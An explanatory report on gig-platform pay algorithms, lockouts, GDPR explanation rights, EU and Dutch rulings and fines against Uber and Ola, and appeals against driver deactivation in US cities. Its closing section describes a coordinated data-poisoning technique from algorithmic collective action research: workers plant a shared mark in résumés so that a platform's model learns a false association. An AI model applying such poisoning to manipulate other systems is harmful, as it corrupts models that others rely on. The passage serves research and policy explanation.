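The original formula allowed 63.1 cents a mile and 28.7 cents a minute, then divided the total by the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' time on the app that they spend carrying passengers. For a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles, the mileage and time amounts come to $13.34. With a utilisation rate of 58 per cent, the minimum is $13.34 divided by 0.58, or $23. The division compensates drivers for waiting time and for the miles they drive without passengers. It also addresses the longer waits that Hall and colleagues found after fare increases,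 because the minimum goes up if the commission updates the rate to reflect them.

The commission wanted drivers to earn at least $17.22 an hour after expenses. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich estimated beforehand that about 85 per cent of drivers earned less than this and that the policy would raise earnings by 22.5 per cent. In a later study with Dmitri Koustas, they found that drivers' pay rose after the rule took effect. This is stronger evidence than the forecast, though Parrott and Reich were evaluating a policy they had helped design.

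The companies responded by limiting when drivers could work. Lyft began locking some drivers out of its app at quiet times in June 2019, and Uber followed in September. Both companies used lockouts widely again in 2024. The formula gave them a reason. If 100 drivers are on the app and 53 have passengers, utilisation is 53 per cent and the minimum for the example trip would be $25.17. If the company locks out nine of the idle drivers, utilisation rises to 58 per cent and the minimum can stay at $23.

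Lockouts can also make drivers' hourly pay look better than it is. A driver who earns $30 an hour over 40 hours on the app, but spends another eight hours locked out and waiting, earns $25 an hour over the full 48. Drivers could use those eight hours for something else only if they knew about the lockout before getting into their cars. In 2025 the commission raised the minimum again and adopted restrictions on lockouts.

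## What courts and regulators have forced platforms to reveal

New York's pay floor raised drivers' pay without requiring Uber to explain how it sets fares. European data protection law, by contrast, gives workers rights to information and human review, but no right to any particular rate of pay. Drivers have used it to demand explanations of how platforms assign trips, set pay and remove accounts. The test of the rulings they won is whether anyone's pay, trips or account changed, or workers only received files.

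### Three rights under the GDPR

British drivers got their trip records for the pay audit under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to a copy of their data. A related right lets people get the data they provided in a machine-readable format, so that they can analyse it or take it to another company.

Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions and their likely consequences. For example, if a trip record shows that a job paid £12, an account of the logic should help the driver understand why it didn't pay £14.

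Article 22 of the GDPR bans organisations from using software alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows exceptions where a law authorises the decision, a contract makes it necessary or the person has consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

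A company can avoid the ban on fully automated decisions by having an employee decide. But *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) notes that under European guidelines the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Someone who confirms every suspension the software proposes without looking at the evidence would not count as deciding.

### The Amsterdam rulings

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so British drivers sued there, with support from Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that, in an early ruling, the district court gave Uber a week to reverse its removal of drivers' accounts. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the ruling covered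 six drivers.

But Uber had not appeared in court, so the ruling gives little indication of how judges would have weighed evidence from both sides. Uber told TaxiPoint that the drivers' representatives had not followed proper legal procedure and that it had only just learned of the judgment. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's headquarters.

Drivers had less success in 2021 when the companies did defend themselves. According to Uber, the court confirmed that Uber's dispatch system did not amount to automated decision-making. The court did order Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers the main criteria behind certain decisions and the role each played (EU Law Analysis, 2021). It also rejected both companies' argument that drivers were abusing their access rights by seeking data to help them bargain collectively, according to Computer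 Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave drivers much more. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* and WageIndicator's *April 2023* describe three cases:

| Who sued | What they wanted explained | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Four drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud | How Uber had concluded that they committed fraud | The factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to challenge them |
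| Six Uber drivers seeking their data | How Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets upfront prices and averages ratings | An explanation of how automated decisions and profiling affect pay and trip assignment, plus internal profiles of the drivers |
| Three Ola drivers seeking their data | Their "fraud probability scores", earnings profiles and job assignments | An explanation of how Ola used the scores and profiles |

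The court granted most of the requests but refused one driver's. It also held that PDF files did not meet the requirement for machine-readable data.

Uber argued that its staff, not its software, had decided to remove the drivers for fraud. The court found that the involvement of these staff in Krakow was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the drivers had no chance to be heard.

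For pay, the difficulty was that Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects, and a single fare may seem too small to qualify. The court considered the fares together, since Uber's pricing system applies to every trip and so determines a driver's income. A driver who is underpaid by 50p a trip loses £50 over a week of 100 trips. The court therefore concluded that the right to an explanation covers pay. It did not establish that Uber pays less to drivers who are willing to accept less.

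Both companies also said that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets. The court replied that this could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could explain part of how the systems worked and keep the rest confidential.

In these rulings, the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading and points out that the Austrian regulator took a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a platform that adds a competent human reviewer may owe the driver less explanation, even if its software still chooses which drivers to investigate.

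### What Uber handed over

Six months later, two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, still had no proper explanation of the decisions. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent them only more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and had not explained the profiling, the factors or the logic behind the decisions. Uber again cited security and trade secrets, and argued that the decisions had not been automated.

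In October 2023, the district court ruled that Uber had failed to comply and owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The total would keep rising until Uber complied. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model. ADCU published its account on the day of the ruling, so it does not cover whether Uber later paid or explained itself.

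These two drivers were due a lot of money in penalties for Uber's failure to disclose information, but the money was not compensation for lost work. The orders that ADCU described required Uber to provide information, not to reinstate drivers or raise their pay. Access requests have been better at obtaining records than explanations, so the British audit still had to infer from past fares how Uber set pay.

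### Fines and changes in practice

A complaint to a regulator can affect more people than a lawsuit by a few drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three fines that followed.

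The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands* reports that Uber had been unclear about how long it kept drivers' data and which countries outside Europe it sent it to. In July 2024, the authority fined Uber €290 million for transferring data outside the European Union.

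The third fine, of nearly €825 million, came in August 2026. It covered 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed them if their ratings stayed low. The regulator found that no human took part in these decisions. This is compatible with the Amsterdam finding that human review was symbolic, because the fraud cases behind the fine were temporary suspensions, while the drivers in court had permanently lost their accounts.

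Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This changes how drivers can lose their accounts. But the case covers nothing after 2022, so Uber probably changed its practice well before the fine, perhaps because of the complaint or the lawsuits. It is unclear whether fewer drivers now lose their accounts, since a human reviewer can approve the same suspensions that the software used to impose alone.

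The fine goes to the Dutch state, so it does not compensate the drivers. Uber has appealed, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that three earlier Dutch fines on the company are also unresolved.

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian delivery company, €2.6 million after examining how it ranked its couriers. The authority ordered the company to check the accuracy of the data its system used, prevent discriminatory use of ratings, and protect couriers' right to contest automated decisions. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million over the company's handling of data on more than 35,000 couriers, and banned it from using facial recognition to check their identity. These orders covered how the system treated couriers as well as what the company told them. The second fine gives some reason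 to doubt that the first changed the company's practices enough.

Labour cases in Italy have dealt with shifts and pay more directly. A Bologna court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. In 2026 a Milan court put the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. According to the headline of a news report that Simet and Bacciarelli link to, Deliveroo's Italian arm is paying workers 40 per cent more after the investigation. If so, workers gained much more clearly than they did from any of the data rulings, and the gain did not depend on their understanding the algorithm.

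### How much a company has to explain

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what companies must tell people about automated decisions, in a case that concerned credit rather than work. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the specific decision, and that the explanation should enable them to contest it, but that a company does not have to provide a mathematical formula that a lay person could not understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

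For example, a platform's software might add three points to a driver's fraud score for each trip the driver cancels after accepting it, add one point for each unusually slow trip, and suspend the driver at 30 points. A driver with eight cancellations and seven slow trips would have 31 points. The platform could keep the formula secret and still tell the driver that one fewer cancellation would have prevented the suspension. Proof that a passenger cancelled one of the eight cancelled trips would then be enough to challenge the decision.

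The same kind of answer could help settle the dispute about personalised pay. A driver offered £12 could ask what the offer would have been if they had refused more trips in the past. An answer of £12.50 would mean their refusals affected the offer, while an answer of £12 would mean they did not.

An explanation helps people only if it is true. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the law gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The company chooses what to tell them and has an interest in avoiding blame. With complex models, researchers can also produce several contradictory explanations of the same result, and outsiders who cannot see the formula or the training data have little chance of checking which is right. Metikoš therefore favours simpler models that people can inspect directly for high-stakes decisions.

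Independent tests are another way to check platforms' algorithms. In Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, a January 2025 letter, 12 organisations asked Uber, Deliveroo and Just Eat Takeaway to let workers and public interest groups test their algorithms. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) also proposes a public register of the algorithms each company uses to manage workers. The register would rate how much each input matters and, where a model is hard to describe, could include examples of similar inputs that led to different results. Drivers could compare these examples with their own offers, though the company would still choose which examples to publish.

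The Court of Justice also ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets can send the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. The company therefore can't simply refuse, but Metikoš warns that companies will easily be able to delay because regulators are overworked. The French drivers' complaint supports his concern, since six years passed before the Dutch regulator fined Uber for the automated removals.

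The court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, from December 2023 and also about credit scores, may help workers more. The court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily, which extends the right to an explanation to some preparatory decisions. A driver might therefore be able to demand an explanation of a fraud score even if an employee formally decided to close the account. The Amsterdam court's restriction to fully automated decisions would then matter less.

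Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. Covington expects courts to consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment when they interpret that article (*CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets*, 2025). Metikoš and Ausloos argue in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025) that the AI Act leaves many of the same legal questions unanswered.

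### The claim over Uber's pay algorithm

Worker Info Exchange is now asking a court to make Uber change how it sets pay, not just explain it. Its international arm, WIE International, sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). By September 2026 it had filed a collective claim in Amsterdam on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in seven countries, including Britain. Innsworth Capital, which funds lawsuits, agreed to pay for the case, as Litigation Finance Insider reports.

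WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, makes three main allegations against Uber. The first is that Uber lets software set pay and assign trips without meaningful human involvement, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. The second is that Uber trains its algorithms on drivers' data without a valid legal basis and without properly informing them. The third is that Uber sent drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without adequate safeguards. WIE International wants the court to stop the first two practices, make Uber destroy the data it used for them, and award drivers compensation.

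The claim relies on estimates that WIE International commissioned from Oxera, an economics consultancy. Oxera found that dynamic pay had reduced hourly earnings for 66.7 per cent of the British drivers in its data and 48 per cent of the Dutch ones. The affected British drivers lost an average of £5,337 a year, and the affected Dutch drivers lost €7,508.

These averages leave out drivers who did not lose money, who made up more than half of the drivers in the Dutch data. If half of a group lost £5,000 a year and the other half gained £5,000, the average loss among the losers would be £5,000, although the group as a whole lost nothing. The figures may help a court decide how much to award particular drivers, but they don't show how dynamic pay affected drivers on average.

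TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that British drivers whose hourly pay fell lost £3.44 an hour after inflation. This is close to the £3.14 fall that Binns and colleagues found across their whole sample. But both analyses used data obtained with Worker Info Exchange's help, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the samples were independent.

Uber rejects the allegations. It says in the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* that it does not use drivers' history of accepting or refusing trips to personalise pay, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. The court has not ruled on the claim, and under Dutch law it must first decide whether WIE International may represent the drivers.

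The drivers could win without proving that pay is personalised. Article 22 covers decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, so it might apply even to a system that offered every nearby driver the same amount. Neither outcome would therefore establish whether Uber pays less to drivers who are willing to accept less.

The claim also does not require drivers to be employees. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber drivers were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). The GDPR still protects them, because it covers anyone whose personal data a company uses.

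Proposed changes to the GDPR could make such claims harder to prepare. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Platforms could argue that workers who request data to audit their pay or prepare to bargain are abusing the right, much as Uber and Ola argued unsuccessfully in 2021.

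### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. Its rules on algorithms fill one gap in the GDPR by covering systems that support a human's decision as well as those that decide alone. They also protect self-employed workers.

Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is not working. They may not try to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in a strike, or use data to infer characteristics such as ethnicity or health. But these rules do not ban platforms from using past refusals to estimate the lowest pay a driver would accept.

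Platforms must tell workers the main factors in their automated decisions and the relative importance of each, including how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. This duty covers systems that set the price of individual jobs. Uber's published list of factors in upfront fares would probably not be enough, because it gives no weights.

The directive does more to protect workers' accounts. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close one. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision, or of a refusal to pay them, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

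Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them. The representatives can call on an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for. Workers also get a private channel for contacting each other. But consultation does not give representatives a veto, and many platform workers have no representatives.

In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell report that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area managed only through an app is not an establishment that can have its own works council, the elected body that represents employees. In Ireland, they write, many employers do not recognise unions, so platforms will probably inform workers directly. In *A window of opportunity at risk*, Witzak (2026) argues that individual rights have little effect on platforms without collective ones, because workers are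 scattered and know much less than the company. He notes that minimum pay would need reforms beyond the directive.

Only four countries put the directive into national law on time. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline, while eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published drafts. It is therefore too early to tell whether the directive has changed anyone's pay or prevented any worker's account from being deactivated.

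### Spain's works councils and the new treaty

Since 2021, Spain has required employers to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of any algorithm or AI system that affects working conditions, hiring or job retention. Parekh and Bell quote a Spanish lawyer who stresses that this applies to any employer, not only platforms. The same reform presumed that delivery couriers were employees, but not ride-hailing drivers.

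A works council can compare how an algorithm affects many employees and raise those effects in negotiations, which an individual worker usually can't do. But the duty to disclose doesn't help employees or self-employed workers who have no council to represent them. There is little public evidence on how many Spanish employers comply or whether disclosure has led to better pay or fairer schedules.

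A new treaty could extend similar rights beyond Europe. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. It requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them, assign tasks or affect their access to work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant automated decisions, and a review if a platform refuses to pay them or suspends or closes their account. They also have the right to see, correct and erase their personal data. The convention binds only countries that ratify it.

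Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) welcomes the treaty but criticises its vague language on automated decisions. The group says reviews must have "appropriate human involvement". Governments will have to decide what that means, and platforms may expect it to require little. Uber described its fraud checks as "meaningful human review" even after the Amsterdam court had called them symbolic.

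## What happens when workers appeal against removal

Once EU countries apply the Platform Work Directive, a driver who loses an account will be able to demand a prompt review. American drivers have no such general right, but some cities and states have created their own appeals processes. Figures from Seattle and Chicago show how many drivers got back to work. They measure contestability, a worker's practical ability to get a decision reviewed and reversed, more directly than any of the evidence on pay does.

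### Appealing to the company

Most American drivers can appeal only to the company that removed them. In the Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), an Uber spokesman said people review every appeal. Lyft said its staff phone the driver, or email if the call fails, and that the driver can submit documents. Drivers replied that they had to communicate through an app, which is especially hard for people who speak English as a second language. One driver, Gregory Hardin, lost his Uber account two weeks after buying a new phone, because Uber had flagged him for being logged in on another device. He wrote a long appeal and several emails, but Uber did not change its decision.

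Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes an appeal that failed despite good evidence. An immigrant couple in the Seattle area bought a new car for $50,000, planning to take turns driving it. The mechanic who inspected the car wrote the model year as 2021 instead of 2022, and a ride-hailing company closed the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple appealed internally, uploading a corrected form and explaining the mistake, but the company answered that its decision was final. A reviewer could have checked the error in minutes by comparing the two forms, though this is the union's account of a case it took on.

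### Seattle's independent appeals

In July 2021 Seattle became the first place in the United States to let ride-hailing drivers take a removal to arbitration, in which an independent person settles the dispute. Drivers Union, a Teamsters affiliate, ran a resolution centre for the city until January 2023. It had lawyers and paralegals to represent drivers, and its staff worked in 14 languages.

University of Washington researchers Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) evaluated the system in *Deactivation with and without Representation* by surveying 134 drivers, holding focus groups with 16 and analysing about 1,400 cases. About 80 per cent of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). Among these drivers, the median suspension was 111 days.

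More than half of the removals were for minor problems, such as an expired licence, a scan of a document instead of the original, or a false finding in an automated background check. About 44 per cent involved safety, including complaints from passengers and reports of reckless driving. Even some of these drivers were not at fault, including one whose car had been hit by a drunk driver.

Because so many cases were about paperwork, the 80 per cent doesn't measure how much the union's help achieved. A driver with an expired licence might have renewed it and returned to work without a lawyer. To measure the effect of representation, researchers would have to compare these drivers with similar ones who appealed alone. Yoon-Hendricks reports the obstacles that drivers without representation faced, but gives no success rate for them. These drivers could phone a support centre or visit a local office,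 but the researchers said both were often unhelpful. Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023) adds that the researchers found a widespread failure to tell drivers why they had lost their accounts or to investigate properly beforehand.

Lyft objected that the study covered only the arbitration centre and ignored the other ways to request a review. The criticism is reasonable, though the omission could bias the result in either direction. If the companies' own channels quickly settled the easy cases, the union was left with harder ones and its success rate is more impressive than it looks. If drivers with simple problems went straight to the union, its success rate is less impressive than it looks.

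Lyft's objection also affects the study's finding about race. Drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. The researchers concluded that companies were removing drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. But white drivers, who were less likely to face a language barrier, may have settled more of their simple cases directly with the companies and brought mainly the difficult ones to the centre.

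A long wait can do much of the same harm as a permanent removal. Uber drivers in the Gridwise figures earned an average of $513 a week, so 111 days without work would cost a driver about $8,100. Some drivers could make up part of this on another app. Anwar Abdella lost his Uber account in September 2022 after two drunk passengers attacked him. He kept driving for Lyft, where he found only part-time work. The police soon dropped the case against him. With the centre's help, he got a response to his inquiries from Uber the following March, and Uber restored his account that August.

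Cases were delayed partly because drivers and their lawyers often had to find out what the accusation was. Drivers Union reported that companies often gave only "violation of community guidelines" as the reason, with no date or incident. The median may also include time before the appeals system existed, because a backlog of drivers who had already lost their accounts came forward when it opened.

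The union represented 479 drivers in the first six months, and 140 of them (29 per cent) had their accounts back by the end of 2021. This share is far below the later 80 per cent, probably because many cases were still open.

### Why Chicago's figure is so much lower

In Chicago, about 3.5 per cent (a little over 1,000) of the more than 30,000 drivers who lost accounts between January 2019 and July 2026 had been reinstated, according to city data in the Economic Hardship Reporting Project's article. NBC Chicago reported a similar figure, 3.7 per cent over five years, from an earlier records request. That figure covers drivers who regained the city licence they need for ride-hailing, which is not quite the same as regaining an account.

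Seattle's percentage covers drivers who got help from the union, while Chicago's covers everyone removed. Suppose 1,000 drivers lose their accounts. Most find other work, give up or know the complaint against them is true, and 100 ask a union for help. The union takes the 50 strongest cases and wins 40. Its success rate is 80 per cent, but only 4 per cent of all removed drivers get their accounts back. The same appeal system could therefore produce both cities' figures.

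The union chose which cases to take. In 2021 it identified 560 removals that it considered unwarranted, and 86 per cent of the drivers it represented were not accused of egregious misconduct. Chicago's total was not filtered this way, so it includes drivers removed for violence as well as those with an expired document. The city's percentage also does not measure how many drivers appealed.

Still, Chicago's rules may make it harder for removed drivers to return. City law provides for a hearing before a driver's licence is revoked, but drivers told NBC Chicago that companies bypass it by closing an account as soon as they receive an allegation, which automatically suspends the licence. The drivers also said there is no clear way to appeal. WBBM Newsradio's *Ex-rideshare driver suing Uber, Lyft, Chicago for violating workers' rights* reports that the city also requires platforms to report removals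 to other companies. A removed driver in Chicago may therefore be unable to fall back on Lyft as Abdella did. The former driver in the WBBM story is challenging the rule in court.

The low reinstatement rate would not be a concern if nearly all the removals were justified. But if one in ten was a mistake, there were at least 3,000 mistakes, and reinstating about 1,000 drivers corrected at most a third of them. Nobody knows the error rate, because no independent body has reviewed a random sample of the removals.

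### Washington State's agreement with Uber

A 2022 state law, supported by Uber, Lyft and Drivers Union, replaced Seattle's programme with a statewide one. The state's labour department pays Drivers Union to run a Driver Resource Center that represents drivers in appeals. In September 2023 the centre and Uber agreed on an appeals procedure, which the department announced in *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023).

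The rules address the vague accusations that had slowed cases in Seattle. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, a company must tell the driver in writing why it closed the account and which policy the driver broke. It must also give contact details for the Driver Resource Center, and either explain how the driver can fix the problem or confirm that the removal is permanent.

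Drivers can appeal only if they have lost access for at least three days in a row, and they cannot appeal some accusations, including discrimination, harassment, physical or sexual assault, and deliberate fraud. The company's allegation is enough to exclude a case, before anyone has established whether it is true. If the couple with the misdated inspection form faced the same accusation under these rules, the company could argue that they had no right to appeal. Such cases may be rare, since fraud allegations made up only 0.6 per cent of the union's cases in 2021, but drivers facing the most damaging accusations have the greatest need for an independent hearing.

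Three years after the agreement, there are no known public figures on how many drivers have appealed under it, how many have won or how long they waited. The state offers drivers clearer rights than Seattle did, but there is less evidence of what those rights achieve.

### New York City's just-cause law

New York City tried to go further by limiting the reasons for which Uber and Lyft could remove drivers. The City Council approved the bill in December 2025 by 40 votes to 7, and in January it overrode the mayor's veto to enact Local Law 52 of 2026. Under the law, as summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), a company would need just cause, a genuine economic reason or a legal obligation to remove a driver. The driver could try to resolve the dispute with the company or ask the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to investigate. If the department found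 the removal wrongful, the driver could get back the account and lost pay.

The law required 14 days' notice, with exceptions for fraud, account sharing and egregious misconduct such as violence or sexual harassment. It also placed the burden of proof on the company. Uber complained that the law would presume every removal wrongful and called the arrangement a "kangaroo court", according to Quartz (2026).

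| System | Who decides | Who helps the driver | What the company must provide | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's and Lyft's own appeals | Company staff | Usually nobody | A reason, often vague | No public figures |
| Seattle, 2021–23 | An arbitrator if the sides cannot agree | Drivers Union | A reason, in practice often vague | About 80% of assisted drivers reactivated, after a median of 111 days |
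| Washington State, since 2023 | Set by the agreement with Uber | Drivers Union | A written reason and the policy broken | No public figures |
| New York City's Local Law 52 | The city department or a court | City investigators | Proof of just cause | Blocked before it took effect |

On 21 July 2026, a week before the law was due to take effect, the federal judge Gregory Woods blocked it while the companies' lawsuits continue. He relied on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which restricts the power of states and cities to interfere with existing contracts. Uber's and Lyft's contracts let them remove drivers, and Woods found that the law would probably impair those contracts substantially (Mealey's, *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft*, 2026). A law can substantially impair contracts if it serves a broad public purpose, but Woods wrote that this one "protects a narrow class of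 drivers" (Wiessner, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*, 2026).

Woods noted that Uber removed only about 1 per cent of its drivers. Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), an opinion article opposing the law, calculates that this would be just under 900 people if Lyft removed drivers at the same rate. But the number removed is a poor measure of how many people a law against unfair removal protects, because drivers who never lose an account may still accept bad trips or put up with abusive passengers to avoid a complaint. Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026) reports that Shekar Krishnan, the bill's sponsor on the council, said the fear of unfair firing hung over almost 100,000 drivers. Woods could accept this and still conclude that a law covering drivers at two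 companies serves too narrow a group.

The companies mainly objected that the notice period would keep dangerous drivers on the road for two weeks. The exception for egregious misconduct addresses much of this concern, since a company could still remove a driver immediately over an alleged assault. It is less clear when the exception covers dangerous driving. According to Reason, the law's definition required "imminent danger to other persons", and the council rejected a broader version covering any conduct that endangers others. A company might therefore hesitate to remove someone immediately after several reports of speeding.

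Uber and Lyft also said that safety and fraud account for more than 92 per cent of removals, according to Ground News' *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*. This figure is based on what drivers were accused of, whether or not they did it, so the misdated inspection form in Seattle would count as fraud.

Two other objections apply regardless of how dangerous the drivers are. Uber argued that giving drivers under investigation passengers' complaints would violate its right to free speech and could put passengers' privacy at risk. The law also applied retroactively to 2019, which Uber said would let more than 12,000 former drivers ask for reinstatement. Wiessner notes that companies might have had to take some of them back solely because they had not received notice under a law that did not yet exist.

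Bhairavi Desai, president of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, called the ruling "misguided" and accused the judge of extreme bias towards corporations. The city said it respectfully disagreed with the ruling. Unions and workers' rights groups have since argued to the Second Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, that Woods was wrong to block the law, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. The law was still blocked in early November 2026.

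Another appeals court has been more favourable to a similar law. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, upheld a separate Seattle ordinance on removing couriers and other app-based workers. Uber and Instacart had argued that it violated their free speech by forcing them to publish policies and disclose information. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the companies, the court held that the free-speech guarantee did not apply and that the ordinance would survive even if it did. The companies asked the court to reconsider. The decision weakens their free-speech argument but doesn't contradict Woods, who relied on the Contracts Clause.

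### The suit over delivery workers

New York passed a separate law for delivery workers, Local Law 34, which is due to take effect in January 2027. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reports that the law requires 120 days' notice of a permanent removal, a stated reason, lesser penalties before removal and an independent appeals process. On 28 October 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop the law.

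Amazon points to Woods's ruling on what it calls a nearly identical law, and says it removes only about 2.9 per cent of its New York drivers, or roughly 2,100 of 73,400. Instacart's rate is about 5 per cent, or some 600 of 12,000 workers. Both are well above the 1 per cent that Woods cited for Uber's drivers, so his argument about a small group would be somewhat weaker here.

The workers also claim a wider public benefit. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a delivery workers' group, says that the threat of removal pushes couriers to ride faster and complete more orders, endangering other people on the street. If the city can prove this, it can better answer the objection that such laws help only a few workers.

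Companies object to giving reasons partly because of fraud. Uber says couriers could use the details of a decision to avoid detection in future. The company could partly address this concern by telling a courier which delivery was in dispute without revealing how its software had flagged it. Instacart's concern about privacy is harder to address, because even a date or an address may reveal which customer complained, and a worker usually needs those facts to answer the complaint. An independent reviewer could decide how much to tell the worker, as European judges and regulators can with trade secrets, but the worker would then have to respond to a partly hidden accusation.

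### Low offers and jobs never shown

A removal is easier to reverse than most of the decisions that determine a driver's pay. Both sides know that it happened and when. The company usually gives some reason, which the driver may be able to disprove with a document or a police decision. If the driver wins, the company can restore the account, and past earnings give a reasonable estimate of the lost pay.

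A driver offered too little for a trip would find it much harder to appeal than a driver who had been removed. To show that a £12 offer should have been £14, the driver would need to know what others were offered for similar trips, and the platform holds those records. Even then, a reviewer could order the company to pay more only if a rule set the right amount. An appeal would also take more time than the £2 is worth, although such losses add up over many trips.

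A legal minimum for pay solves part of this problem by giving everyone a figure to check their pay against. Besides its work on removals, Drivers Union helped Seattle drivers audit their pay records against the city's minimum and file complaints when they were underpaid. But drivers could not use the minimum to challenge an offer that was above it but lower than another driver's.

A job that the app never shows is even harder to contest than a removal, because the driver doesn't know it existed. Washington's rules apply when a company blocks or restricts a driver's access for at least three days. A driver who can still log in but receives half as many offers would struggle to show that the company had restricted their access, since a quiet week looks the same. A company that had to justify every removal could, in principle, send an unwanted driver fewer trips until the driver quit. No platform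 is known to do this, but drivers would find it very hard to tell if one did.

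## How workers pool knowledge and bargain over algorithms

A hundred drivers who compare their offers can tell a restricted account from a quiet week much better than one driver can. If most of them were as busy as usual in the same district, a quiet week would not explain one driver's missing offers.

Drivers who pool their records can also learn what the platform is paying. Suppose half the trips in a district pay £16 and half pay £8. A driver who estimates this split from 20 offers has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. With 2,000 offers from a hundred drivers, the margin falls to about 2 points, and the drivers have their estimate before the platform has had much time to change the split. The pessimist in the waiting example, who thought only one offer in ten was good, would soon stop accepting £8. If the platform personalised its offers, drivers could not learn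 their own odds from the average, but they could see from the pooled record who was getting less.

Workers' shared pay records have to include ordinary offers, because drivers on forums like to post screenshots of high surges, which alone would make pay look better than it is. Tools such as FairFare and the Shipt Calculator reduce this bias by collecting pay records systematically. Another tool, Turkopticon, pools workers' ratings of employers.

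### Changing what the software learns

Workers can also act together to change the data that a platform learns from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be for this to succeed. In one of their examples, a freelance platform uses software to tag résumés with skills. A group of freelancers agrees to put the same unusual mark, such as a rare character, in their résumés and to list the same skill. The software learns to associate the mark with the skill, and then gives that tag to anyone who uses the mark.

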